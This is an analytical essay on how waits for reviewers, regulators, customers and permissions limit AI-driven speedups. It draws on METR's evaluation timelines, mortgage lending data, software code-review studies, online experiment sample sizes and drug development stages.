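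An agent can improve its chances of anticipating reviewers' objections by listing more of them. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model's reviews covered 52% of the human reviewers' pooled concerns about papers at ICLR and 33% at the journal *Nature Communications*, compared with 27% and 14% for a human reviewer. But the model raised a median of 36 concerns per review and the humans 11, and most of its advantage disappeared after an adjustment for length. An author with fast agents can address 36 concerns quickly if they only require rewriting. However, the AI reviews included requests for extra experiments or analyses more often than the human ones did, which could add days of machine time.

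AI models can predict overall survey results better than individual answers or differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to predict answers to established surveys. When the models gave probabilities for each answer, they closely matched the overall distribution of American social attitudes. But they predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple demographic lookup table, and they greatly exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest. An agent might therefore guess roughly what share of programmers would agree with a statement, but METR would still need a real survey to compare junior programmers with senior ones.

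Models' guesses about the results of experiments are already good enough to help choose which ones to run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the effect of proposed changes to machine-learning programs on the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only half of the variation in results. The paper estimates that the idea the model ranked highest would, on average, achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

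*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much time better choices of experiments save. Models and human experts each designed a sequence of experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all on a single chip. The best expert needed about 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4). If METR's fine-tuning time shrank by that factor, from ten days to a little over four, the project would still take 42 days because of the wait for access.

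### Starting before the answer comes

A team can also guess the reply and begin the next step while it waits. Computer engineers call this speculative execution, and some AI agents already do it while waiting for slow software or for people. According to *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a correct guess saves at most the time that the agent's own next piece of work would have taken. METR's agent has two hours of work to do after the laboratory's 14-day review, so a correct guess would save at most two hours.

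The gain is larger when the next step is itself a long wait. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, analyse a chain of requests in which each depends on the answer to the one before. While the first is pending, a fast model guesses the answer and sends the second. If the guess is right, two requests finish in about the time of one. With guesses that take no time and are right with probability p, an average of 1 + p requests finish per wait. The share of time saved is therefore

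p/(1 + p),

which is a third when p is 0.5 and a half when every guess is right. Looking more than one step ahead could save more. In their experiments, the guesses were right up to 55% of the time and the agents finished up to 20% sooner.

A wrong guess costs software almost nothing, because it throws away the result and carries on. People who have started reading the wrong version of a paper lose time. If a right guess saves D days and a wrong one costs C days of rework, the expected saving is

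pD − (1 − p)C,

and guessing is worthwhile when p is greater than C/(C + D).

METR could, for example, send its draft to the laboratory while its own leaders were still reviewing it. If the leaders wanted no important changes, METR would save the five days of internal review. Otherwise, the laboratory might need, say, three extra days to sort out the new version. If the chance of no important changes is 80%, the expected saving is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 days, or about 8% of the project. At 50% the expected saving is one day, and below 37.5% METR would do better to wait. A laboratory that received too many unfinished drafts might also start to give them low priority.

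Records of earlier answers improve the guesses. Li and colleagues gave an agent's guesser a memory of past cases, including its own mistakes. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 40% in a simulation of household chores, where the same sequences recurred, but only from 13% to 20% in customer service. By the same logic, an agent should learn fairly quickly to anticipate a reviewer who asks every author for error bars, but it would have more trouble with one who usually objects to something specific to the paper.

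### When the project needs permission

All of this works best when the project needs information from the other person. If it needs their permission, it has to wait even when an agent correctly predicts that they will say yes. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's published account of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review did not lead METR to change any conclusions. An agent could probably have predicted this, but METR would still have had to wait, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

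Starting early doesn't help here either. Ye and colleagues allow it only for steps that have no outside effects or that someone can reverse, and METR can't take back a confidential detail after publishing it. Starting early also doesn't help with the wait for the unreleased model, because METR would have no model to test even if it were certain the answer would be yes. An agent could guess the model's scores, but evaluations are meant partly to catch what nobody expected, and readers would have little reason to accept a guess as evidence.

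METR can still publish some results sooner by separating them from those that need permission. It was free to publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on information that had become public. In the 42-day project, a first paper covering only the public and fine-tuned models would not need the laboratory's 14-day review and could appear after about 28 days. The results for the unreleased model would follow.

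The other way is to negotiate different terms beforehand. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed that they would have no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft only as notice, one week before the planned publication date. In Kwa's timetable, a week's notice that ran alongside the final internal review would cut the project from 42 days to 32, the same reduction as guessing all of the leaders' comments perfectly. The companies still decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and until they had approved any, each could leave the project without METR telling the public. METR therefore still had to wait for permission, but it did this before writing the public report.

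## Mortgage lending: what automation did to processing times

Mortgage lending is routine work, not research, but it is one of the few industries with good records of lead times from before and after firms automated their own steps. Rocket Mortgage, an online service that the American lender Quicken Loans introduced in 2015, could decide on an application in as little as eight minutes, but the borrower still waited weeks for the money.

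The lead time runs from the application to the closing, when the money and the deed to the home change hands. These are the main steps:

| Step | Who does it | Internal or external |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the application | lender | internal |
| Sending pay slips, bank statements and tax returns | borrower | external |
| Checking credit, income and savings | lender | internal |
| Underwriting (deciding whether to lend) | lender | internal |
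| Appraisal (valuing the home) | appraiser | external |
| Title search (checking who owns the home) | title company | external |
| Notice of the final terms | the law sets a minimum wait | external |
| Closing | borrower, lender, title company and any seller | both |

AmeriSave, a mortgage lender, explains to its customers that the lender must send the final terms at least three business days before the borrower signs. This wait gives the borrower time to read the terms. It is not time spent waiting for a reply or a physical process, and extra staff would not shorten it. Several of the other steps can overlap, so a faster income check may not bring the closing forward if the appraiser has not yet reported.

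Lenders automated the credit decision first. In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released software that used rules to assess applications. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) estimates that adopting the software cut the average time from application to closing by only about four days. Rejections sped up more, probably because a rejected application needs no title search or closing, so the credit decision takes up more of the total time.

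### Online lenders compared with the rest

Lenders that moved the whole application online gained more. Fuster, Plosser and colleagues measured the difference in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2018), using records that American lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The records cover nearly all mortgage applications, and a version restricted to users within the Federal Reserve System includes exact dates. The study covers applications from January 2010 to June 2016, when online lenders' share of the market grew from 2% to 8%.

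The researchers started applications with 135 large nonbank lenders to find out which had automated. They counted a lender as online if they could get provisional approval on its website without talking to a loan officer. They then compared loans from online and traditional lenders in the same neighbourhood and month, adjusting for the borrower's income, race and gender, and for loan size, property type and any government insurance.

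Loans to buy a home took 52 days on average. Online lenders were 7.5 to 9.4 days faster, depending on the adjustments, and the researchers' preferred estimate was 9.2 days, a speedup of about 1.2. Refinancing, or replacing an existing mortgage with a new one, took 51 days on average. Online lenders were 9.3 to 14.6 days faster, and the preferred estimate was 14.6 days, a speedup of about 1.4. Purchase loans were faster mostly because fewer of them were very slow, while refinancing was faster for quick and slow loans alike. Fuster and colleagues suggest that refinancing leaves more to automate, since a purchase always needed an appraisal by someone local.

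Differences between borrowers don't seem to explain why online lenders were faster. If organised borrowers had simply chosen online lenders, adjusting for borrower and loan characteristics should have narrowed the gap in processing times, but it tended to widen it. Online lenders also grew most in places where mortgages had been slow before they arrived.

The speed does not seem to have come from careless checking. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which were the riskiest part of the market, those from online lenders were about 25% less likely to fall at least 90 days behind on payments than those from other lenders, after adjusting for credit score, debt and the size of the down payment.

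The speedups of 1.2 and 1.4 are not ceilings. Online lenders still employed human underwriters, and a lender whose own work took no time could have saved more. Some of the time saved also came from shortening an external wait, because the software fetched bank statements and tax returns directly and the lender didn't have to wait for the borrower to find them.

### What happened when applications surged

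When interest rates fall, millions of Americans try to refinance at once. Between 2010 and 2016, the busiest month brought almost three times as many applications as the quietest, and the median processing time varied between 37 and 51 days. Fuster and colleagues found that 10% more applications nationwide added 1.3 days at traditional lenders and 0.7 days at online ones. They estimated that a doubling would add 13.5 and 7.5 days, but those figures look too high. Their model uses the logarithm of applications, so the 10% effects imply about 9 and 5 days for a doubling. By either calculation, processing times rose about half as much at online lenders, and this was not because they turned more people down.

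One would expect this from a queue. By the single-reviewer formula, if an underwriter needs a day per file and is busy 80% of the time, 10% more files raise the average reply time from five days to 8.3. If software halves the work per file, the same underwriter is busy 40% of the time, and 10% more files add less than two hours. But if the lender lays off staff until everyone is 80% busy again, it loses the spare capacity, and the next surge will hurt it about as much as before.

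Interest rates fell to record lows during the pandemic in 2020, and by then 91% of lenders took applications online. *How Resilient Is Mortgage Credit Supply?* (Fuster, Hizmo and colleagues, 2021) found that processing times rose by 11 to 13 days at the peak, from about 48. Just before the pandemic, online lenders were six or seven days faster than other nonbank lenders. That lead had been shrinking by about half a day a year as online lending spread, and it shrank by up to two more days during the surge in applications. The earlier finding that online lenders cope better with surges therefore no longer held once most of the industry had similar tools.

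Much of the extra delay seems to have arisen inside the lenders. Loans per loan officer rose from 5.3 a month in early 2020 to more than 8. Lenders advertised for more officers, but new ones needed a licence, which required fingerprints and an exam, and half of the fingerprinting sites had closed. Fuster, Hizmo and colleagues estimate that by October 2020 the industry had gained about 11,200 fewer new licences than normal. Appraisers work locally, so if the main queue had been for appraisals, delays should have been worst where applications grew most. The study found almost no such pattern, but applications grew so strongly everywhere that this test is not very sensitive.

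Lenders also raised their prices, roughly doubling their margin on each loan between January and mid-April 2020. The higher prices presumably put off some borrowers and kept the queue from growing even longer.

### Closing times before and after online lending

About twenty years ago, a typical mortgage took 45 to 60 days, according to the industry newsletter Chrisman Commentary (2025). ICE (2026), which runs software that many lenders use, reported an average of 38.2 days in March 2026. If both figures are right, two decades of automation made mortgages 1.2 to 1.6 times faster.

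Average closing times rose and fell in the years between. Ellie Mae, the software company that ICE later bought, recorded an average of 40 days in August 2011. A wave of refinancing pushed it to 49 days a year later, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Ellie Mae* (2012). It fell to 37 days by July 2014, when online lenders still had a small share of the market. Ellie Mae's chief operating officer told American Banker, in *Survey Shows Average Mortgage Closing Time Hits Three Year Low*, that lower volume was obviously a factor. The average reached 58 days in January 2021, during the pandemic surge, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA). The mix of lenders and loans behind these averages has changed, so a difference of a day between 2014 and 2026 means little. But a quiet month in 2014 was about as fast as a month in 2026, and the swings between busy and quiet periods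 are larger than the reduction Fuster, Plosser and colleagues attribute to online lending.

The choice of starting year can also make technology look more effective than it was. Freddie Mac's *Mortgage Closing Cycle Time Benchmark Study* (2020) credits digital tools for a fall in the average closing time from 46 days in 2016 to 40 in 2019. But lenders had to rearrange their work to comply with new federal disclosure rules that took effect in October 2015. By January 2016 Ellie Mae's average had risen four days to 50, according to RISMedia, a property news service. It had fallen to 43 by March 2017, as ALTA's *Closing Times Sink to Pre-TRID Days* (2017) reported. Some of the improvement since 2016 was therefore recovery from the new rules. Lenders had probably learned to prepare the notices while other steps were still under way, so that the wait required by law no longer delayed closing.

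The newest AI tools have not yet made a visible difference to average closing times. Purchase loans closed in 36.8 days in March 2026, the fastest since ICE began tracking them in 2019, but only half a day faster than in March 2025. Refinancing had more than doubled over the year, which would tend to slow lenders down, so the tools may have saved more than half a day. ICE does not attribute any of the gain to AI. Tomo's *Online Mortgage Close Time* advertises closings in "as little as 12 to 21 days", but a lender's best cases don't show what its software would do for an average borrower.

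### Waiving the appraisal

An appraiser has to find a free day, visit the home and write a report. Freddie Mac waives the appraisal for some loans, which removes this wait but leaves Freddie Mac with more of the risk that the home is worth less than the borrower says. Waivers should also shorten the wait for borrowers who still need an appraisal, because fewer people need the same appraisers.

Freddie Mac reports that loans using its digital tools, which include appraisal waivers and automatic checks of income and savings, closed nine to ten days sooner. It does not separate the effect of the waivers from that of the automatic checks, and it has an interest in promoting both. Simple loans are also more likely to qualify for a waiver, and they would probably have closed faster anyway.

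The same report contains evidence that these tools account for little of the difference in speed between lenders. In the second quarter of 2020, the fastest quarter of lenders took 32 days on average and the slowest quarter took 52. The fastest lenders used the tools for 81% of the loans they put through Freddie Mac's underwriting software, and the slowest used them for 68%. If the tools saved ten days on each loan they were used for, this 13-point difference in use would account for 1.3 days of the 20-day gap.

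How much time an appraisal waiver saves depends on what else has to be finished before closing. If the appraisal would have been the last item to arrive in a refinance, the waiver lets the loan close as soon as the next-slowest item, perhaps the title search, is done. In a purchase, the buyer and seller may also have to arrange inspections, repairs and movers, so a lender that is ready ten days early may still have to wait for the seller to move out.

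Electronic closing has the same limitation. Signing on a screen saves travel and paperwork and can remove the wait for a time when everyone can meet, but it does not shorten the three-day notice period or the wait for the occupants to move out. Freddie Mac lists electronic mortgages among the tools that fast lenders adopt, but does not separately estimate the time they save.

### How much of the remaining wait is external

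The published averages do not cleanly separate the lender's own work from time spent waiting for outsiders. ICE splits a purchase into 11 days before the borrower locks in an interest rate and 26 days afterwards, but both the lender and outsiders work in each period. In MBA's figures for 2019, a loan against a home the borrower already owned took 43 days, including 27 before the underwriter's final decision. A home-equity credit line took 36 days, including 21 before the decision. So even with no seller involved, 15 or 16 days remained after the decision. Some of that time went on the lender's own paperwork, and some of the time before the decision was spent waiting for the borrower.

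Slow and fast lenders deal with much the same appraisers, title companies and laws, so the gap between them gives a rough limit on how much of the delay is outside a lender's control. If the slowest quarter of lenders could have matched the fastest, at least 20 of their 52 days were avoidable, and no more than about 60% of their lead time was unavoidable waiting. The limit is rough because differences in customers could account for part of the gap. Still, it suggests that an eight-minute decision followed by a five-week wait is weak evidence that outsiders cause the wait, since files may also be waiting for the lender's own employees after the automated decision.

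Research differs from mortgage lending in ways that push the estimated speedup in both directions. A lender does little work on each mortgage, whereas researchers may spend months on a project before anyone outside sees it, so AI has more internal work to speed up. But mortgage applicants mostly supply standard documents, which they can gather in advance, while a reviewer of new research can ask for something nobody had thought of, and the answer may raise another question.

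Waivers will probably carry over least well to research and development. Freddie Mac can waive an appraisal when past sales of similar homes already give a good idea of the price. The water utility could skip the tank test for a pump almost identical to ten it has already tested, but it would most want to test a pump that works in a new way.

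## Software: waiting for reviewers and customers

Unlike a mortgage lender, a software company may spend weeks on the work itself, writing a single feature, and AI agents can now do much of that writing. Physical processes rarely cause delays, since tests take machine time but nothing has to cure or grow. The remaining time is mostly spent waiting for colleagues to check the code, outsiders to approve it, and customers to use it so the company can learn whether it works.

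Suppose a company sells invoicing software over the web and wants to add automatic payment reminders. The change goes through these steps:

| Step | Who the company waits for | Have agents shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | customers, who explain what they need | partly: drafts are quick, customers' answers are not |
| Writing the code | nobody | yes, greatly |
| Code review | a colleague, or an open-source maintainer | partly, where AI does the review |
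| Testing | machines | partly: agents write the tests, which still have to run |
| Security approval | its own security team, or a client's | little |
| Release | its own staff, or an app store | little |
| Customer use | customers | no |
| Feedback | customers, then its own analysts | partly: analysis is quick once the data exist |

A company can assign more reviewers to its developers' code, drop the review requirement or give the job to an AI, so the wait for a colleague's review is internal, although it feels external to the developer. The company can't do any of this when the reviewer is an app store, a client's security team or the maintainers of an open-source library, who are often volunteers with no duty to answer.

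The steps after coding took a long time at many companies even before agents became common. In the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a research programme at Google, about 24% of respondents said a code change reaches users less than a day after a developer commits it (saves it to the shared record), 32% said between a day and a week, and 43.5% said more than a week. If a team spends five days writing a change and ten more getting it to users, instant coding makes the whole process only 1.5 times faster.

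Atlassian, which sells project-management software, suggests that individual work takes up roughly half the time at a small start-up and closer to a tenth at a heavily regulated company. If AI sped up only individual work, those shares would limit the overall speedup to factors of 2 and about 1.1, respectively, but Atlassian cites no data for the shares.

### Review times since coding agents arrived

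The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study counted 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for approval before joining the main code. By the end of the study period, the average active developer opened 2.1 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The study attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

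The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by having people check less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

Changes that still received a full human review took longer. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging (joining the main code). That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. So developers' output doubled, while fully reviewed changes took at least as long as before to merge. These times are measured from the first commit, so they probably leave out much of the time that agents save before then.

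Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found a far larger increase. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, and its report covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. The median time in review was 5.4 times as long in the high-use quarters, and the average was three times as long. The median wait for a first review was 2.6 times as long. A year earlier, Faros had found a 91% increase in review time among about 10,000 developers.

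There are reasons to doubt the size of these increases. For most teams, the quarters with the most AI use were presumably the most recent, so the comparison includes whatever else changed at those companies over two years. Faros also reported only statistically significant results, which tends to favour large effects. And if developers merged 16% more pull requests, as Faros found, while each pull request spent three times as long in review, Little's law implies that about 3.5 times as many were under review at any time. Managers would surely have noticed that, and any company could check by counting its pull requests under review.

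Unfinished work does seem to have increased somewhat. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the software-testing company CircleCI, drew on 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. Activity on changes still in development had risen 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering faster.

Reviewers also say that the job has become harder. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 in the summer of 2026. Among those who could compare, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Developers more often saw pull requests that were too large or that the author could not explain. They also discussed designs less before submitting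 code, so a disagreement that a short conversation could have settled may now surface during review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck.

Studies of public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, suggest the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-written pull requests merged several times faster than human ones and drew less discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but called the difference negligible. These results don't show that reviewers have become faster, because many agent-written pull requests didn't have to wait for anyone else's review. In the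 first study, 40% of them had no reviewer except the person who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones.

Findings conflict on whether people are checking less. Human review became rarer at He and colleagues' company. On GitHub, the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their trends reverse under equally reasonable definitions, for example, depending on whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

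Studies also disagree about whether AI-generated code needs more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, they found no difference in rounds, but the AI-written changes took 20% longer from first human review to merging.

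Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. If agents fill a team's review queue, every change waits longer, including those written by hand. Comparing agent-written with human-written changes misses this delay because both wait in the same queue. Comparing a team with its own past captures the delay, but also the effects of everything else that changed over that time. The 28-month record of one company by He and colleagues is probably the best guide, and it suggests that thorough review became moderately slower and much rarer. But that company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so thorough review may have slowed and declined less at other companies.

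In DORA's 2024 survey results, which DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief* reproduces, each 25% increase in AI adoption went with 3.1% faster code review but 1.5% lower delivery throughput. In the 2025 survey, throughput rose with AI use. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the change was not huge but was "decidedly an improvement". DORA relies on what people report about their teams, and developers who feel faster may overestimate how much faster the whole process has become.

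### How long an online experiment takes

After releasing a change, the company still has to find out whether it helps. Comparing sales before and after can mislead, because a holiday or a competitor's price cut may also have affected sales. Many companies therefore run online experiments, in which a random half of visitors see the new version and the rest see the old one.

Suppose 5% of visitors to the invoicing company's sign-up page subscribe, and the company wants to know whether a new page raises this to 5.5%. With n visitors in each group, the difference between the two subscription rates has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the usual rate. Experimenters commonly accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. For that, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors.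 Solving for n gives roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

With p = 0.05 and d = 0.005, each group needs 30,400 visitors. If the page has 5,000 visitors a day, filling both groups takes just over 12 days. The company should run the test for 14 days so that it includes each day of the week equally often, because people who look for invoicing software on a Sunday may differ from those who look on a Tuesday.

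The difference d is squared, so detecting half the effect takes four times as many visitors:

| Rise in subscriptions | Visitors needed | Days at 5,000 a day | Whole weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 15,200 | 3 | 1 |
| 5% to 5.5% | 60,800 | 12 | 2 |
| 5% to 5.25% | 243,200 | 49 | 7 |
| 5% to 5.05% | 6,080,000 | 1,216 | 174 |

The company is waiting for enough people to visit the site, not for anyone to reply, and an agent that designs the page in a minute doesn't make them arrive sooner. A site with a hundred times as many visitors could detect the smallest effect in the table in two weeks instead of more than three years. Companies with many users can therefore learn from small improvements that a start-up could never measure. The waits tend to grow as a product matures and the large improvements run out.

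The company can run several experiments on the same visitors if the changes don't affect one another, such as a new sign-up page and a new invoice layout. But when each idea depends on the result of the last, two-week tests allow at most 26 rounds a year. Testing several versions of the same page also means dividing the visitors among them. If agents produce ten new pages and the company tests them all against the old one, it needs eleven groups of 30,400, which takes ten weeks. It should also require stronger evidence, because making ten comparisons raises the odds of a false winner.

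If the company cares whether subscribers are still paying after three months, it has to wait another three months after the last visitor enters the test. Measuring clicks would give an answer sooner, but a page that attracts clicks may also attract people who soon cancel. A team in a hurry may also check the results daily and stop the test as soon as they look good. This practice raises the chance of a false alarm well above 5% unless the team uses a statistical method that allows for repeated checks.

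### Business customers

A business customer may take much longer to start using the software. A hospital might try the invoicing software in one department, have its security team ask how the company stores data, negotiate a contract and then train its staff.

Businesses can be slow to use software they have bought, and AI coding tools are a well-documented example. The company that He and colleagues studied let its developers use these tools without limits, but it took ten months to reach its target. Light users gained nothing, and each new model took months to spread through the company. Between Faros's 2025 and 2026 reports, the share of developers who used an AI tool every week rose from 40% to 60%, while the share with a licence stayed flat. The two reports cover different sets of companies, but evidently many firms had bought the software well before their developers used it regularly.

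Early feedback from a new customer can also be misleading. DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Kodus' *The ROI of AI in Software Development Runs Through Code Review* attributes the dip partly to time spent learning the tools and extra effort reviewing AI-generated code. A supplier that judged its product by a client's first month might therefore change something that already worked.

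These records leave out the time that buyers spent choosing, testing and approving the tools. How much that time slows development depends on how often it recurs. Suppose the invoicing company takes 30 days to build its first version and the hospital takes 90 days to approve and install it. If building became instant, the total would fall from 120 days to 90, a speedup of 1.3 times. If the software runs on the company's own servers and the hospital accepts updates without a new approval, later changes avoid the wait. An improvement that used to take nine days to build and one to release would then take one day, a tenfold speedup. But if the hospital tests every new version for 30 days, the same improvement would go from 40 days to 31, again a speedup of only 1.3 times.

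Some feedback also has to wait for scheduled events in the client's business. The hospital's accountants can't report whether the software handles the end of the financial year correctly until the year ends, even if they reply to emails promptly.

### Ways to shorten the waits

Automated review eliminates the wait for a colleague only if a colleague no longer has to review the code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had used AI for review and 68% said it made them faster, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume of reviews than those who hadn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers were more likely to turn to AI. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI involvement was associated with shorter delays in projects that had adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents, and with longer delays in those that had rushed to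 adopt earlier language models.

Replacing human reviewers with AI weakens the check on code, though it is hard to measure by how much. A study by He and colleagues found that the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly as AI review spread. Faros reported more than three times as many production incidents per pull request at high AI use. These findings could both be true, since developers often repair a fault without reversing the change that caused it, but Faros's figure has the same weaknesses as its data on review times. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those same agents had written. An agent that misunderstood what the customer wanted could easily miss the mistake when reviewing its own code.

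Using AI before the human review is safer. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to work through an AI's comments before submitting their work for review. The reviewer then has fewer faults to find, which shortens the wait while keeping the human check. Developers in the survey rated moving work from reviewers back to authors and tools among the most helpful changes.

Submitting smaller changes shortens review too. Under the single-reviewer formula, splitting each change into two equal pieces doubles the number of requests but halves the time each takes to handle. Utilisation stays the same, so each piece comes back in half the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a reviewer has to work out the context of each piece, and there is no gain if the second piece has to wait for approval of the first. DORA found that teams working in small batches had less friction and better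 products, according to *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026). However, companies seem to be moving towards larger changes. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 lines to 61, and Faros found a 51% increase in average size.

Small changes are easier to review but harder to test on customers. A company might need about two weeks of visitors to test a new sign-up page that would raise the share who subscribe from 5% to 5.5%. If it split the page into two changes with equal effects, it would need about seven weeks of visitors to test each one. It is better to review the changes separately, keep them switched off, and then turn them on together for a single experiment.

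In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small share of customers, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The first customers get it sooner, because some of the checking happens while they use it, but the last ones may wait longer. A fault that affects everybody shows up almost at once and harms only the first group. Rare faults take longer to find. About 3,000 customers have to use the new version for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one customer in 1,000. Reaching that many takes six days if 10% of the 5,000 daily visitors get the new version. A staged release weakens the check before release and adds another one after it. This works for a website but not for software the company can't easily recall.

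Simulated users, which are AI models playing the part of customers, could remove the wait if they behaved enough like real customers. A company can run a million of them overnight, but running more reduces only chance variation, not the model's own error. To detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the model's error in comparing the two pages would have to be well under half a percentage point. Models like those Chen and colleagues tested, which greatly exaggerated the differences between groups, might also badly misjudge which customers would like a feature.

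Simulated users should be more useful for detecting that people can't find a button, or for narrowing a list of designs to test. If the company uses them to cut the ten new sign-up pages to the two most promising, it might discard the best page, but the real experiment then needs only three groups and takes three weeks instead of ten.

A supplier can also place an engineer in the client's office. Suppose the developers have 20 questions, each depending on the previous answer. At 19 hours per reply, the average in Kooti and colleagues' email data, the answers take 16 days. An engineer sitting beside the hospital's accountants might get them in an afternoon, and would also see problems that nobody thought to report. This shortens reply time without weakening any check, but the hospital's security team still has to approve the software. It is also expensive, since each engineer serves one client,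 and a feature that suits one hospital's accountants may not suit another's.

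## Drug development: waiting for regulators, trial sites and patients

Governments make companies test a drug in stages, and get permission before the first human trial and again before the first sale. They require this because a company can't take back a dose that a patient has swallowed, whereas a software company can switch off a faulty feature in minutes.

In the non-clinical stage, researchers choose a biological target, such as a protein involved in the disease. They look for a compound that acts on it, improve the compound and test it in animals. In the United States, the company then needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to give the drug to people. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether people tolerate the drug, and at what dose. Phase 2 trials check for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials test whether it works in a larger group of patients. The company then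 asks the FDA for approval to sell it.

Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, estimated how long each stage takes:

| Stage | People in an average trial | Average duration in months | Months until the next stage starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical | – | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 27.8 | 16.6 |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 38.0 | 25.9 |
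| FDA review | – | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Total | | 147.2 | 117.1 |

Adding up the durations gives more than 12 years, which is too long because the phases overlap. A company can begin Phase 2 once it has early safety results, while some Phase 1 trials are still running. Sertkaya and Berger adjusted for this with ratios from an older study, in which Phase 1 lasted 33.1 months but Phase 2 began 19.8 months after Phase 1 started. Applying that ratio to their own Phase 1 average of 27.8 months gives 27.8 × 19.8/33.1 = 16.6 months from the start of Phase 1 to the start of Phase 2. The same method gives 27.2 months from the start of Phase 2 to the start of Phase 3, and 25.9 months from there to the application. The critical path is therefore about 117 months, or nearly ten years.

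These averages differ widely between diseases. The review alone takes 9.6 months for cancer drugs and 31.7 months for drugs used in pain and anaesthesia.

### What faster discovery would save

Most of the excitement about AI in medicine concerns the non-clinical stage. If AI made that stage instant, the remaining stages would still take 85.9 months, and a new drug would arrive 1.4 times faster. In 2026, the FDA decided on one application in 44 days. If it also reviewed every drug that quickly, the total would fall to 71 months, making development 1.6 times faster than it is now.

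| What changes | Months left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical stage takes half as long | 101.5 | 1.2 |
| Non-clinical stage becomes instant | 85.9 | 1.4 |
| FDA review takes 44 days | 102.3 | 1.1 |
| Instant non-clinical stage and 44-day review | 71.1 | 1.6 |
| The same, and the three phases take half as long | 36.3 | 3.2 |

Nobody could fully achieve either change. The non-clinical stage includes animal studies and the wait for permission to start human trials. The 16.2 months of review include the time companies spend answering the FDA's questions and amending their applications, so a faster regulator could shorten only part of the review.

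### How far the laboratory stage can shrink

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated what much more capable AI could do for laboratory research. From 20 speedups reported in earlier publications, they chose a factor of 100 for cognitive work, such as analysing data, and 25 for physical work that robots could take over. They then imagined a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, three of which consist of waiting for cells or animals to grow. The project shrinks to

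24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months,

which is ten times faster. The three months of biology were 8% of the original project and are 83% of the accelerated one.

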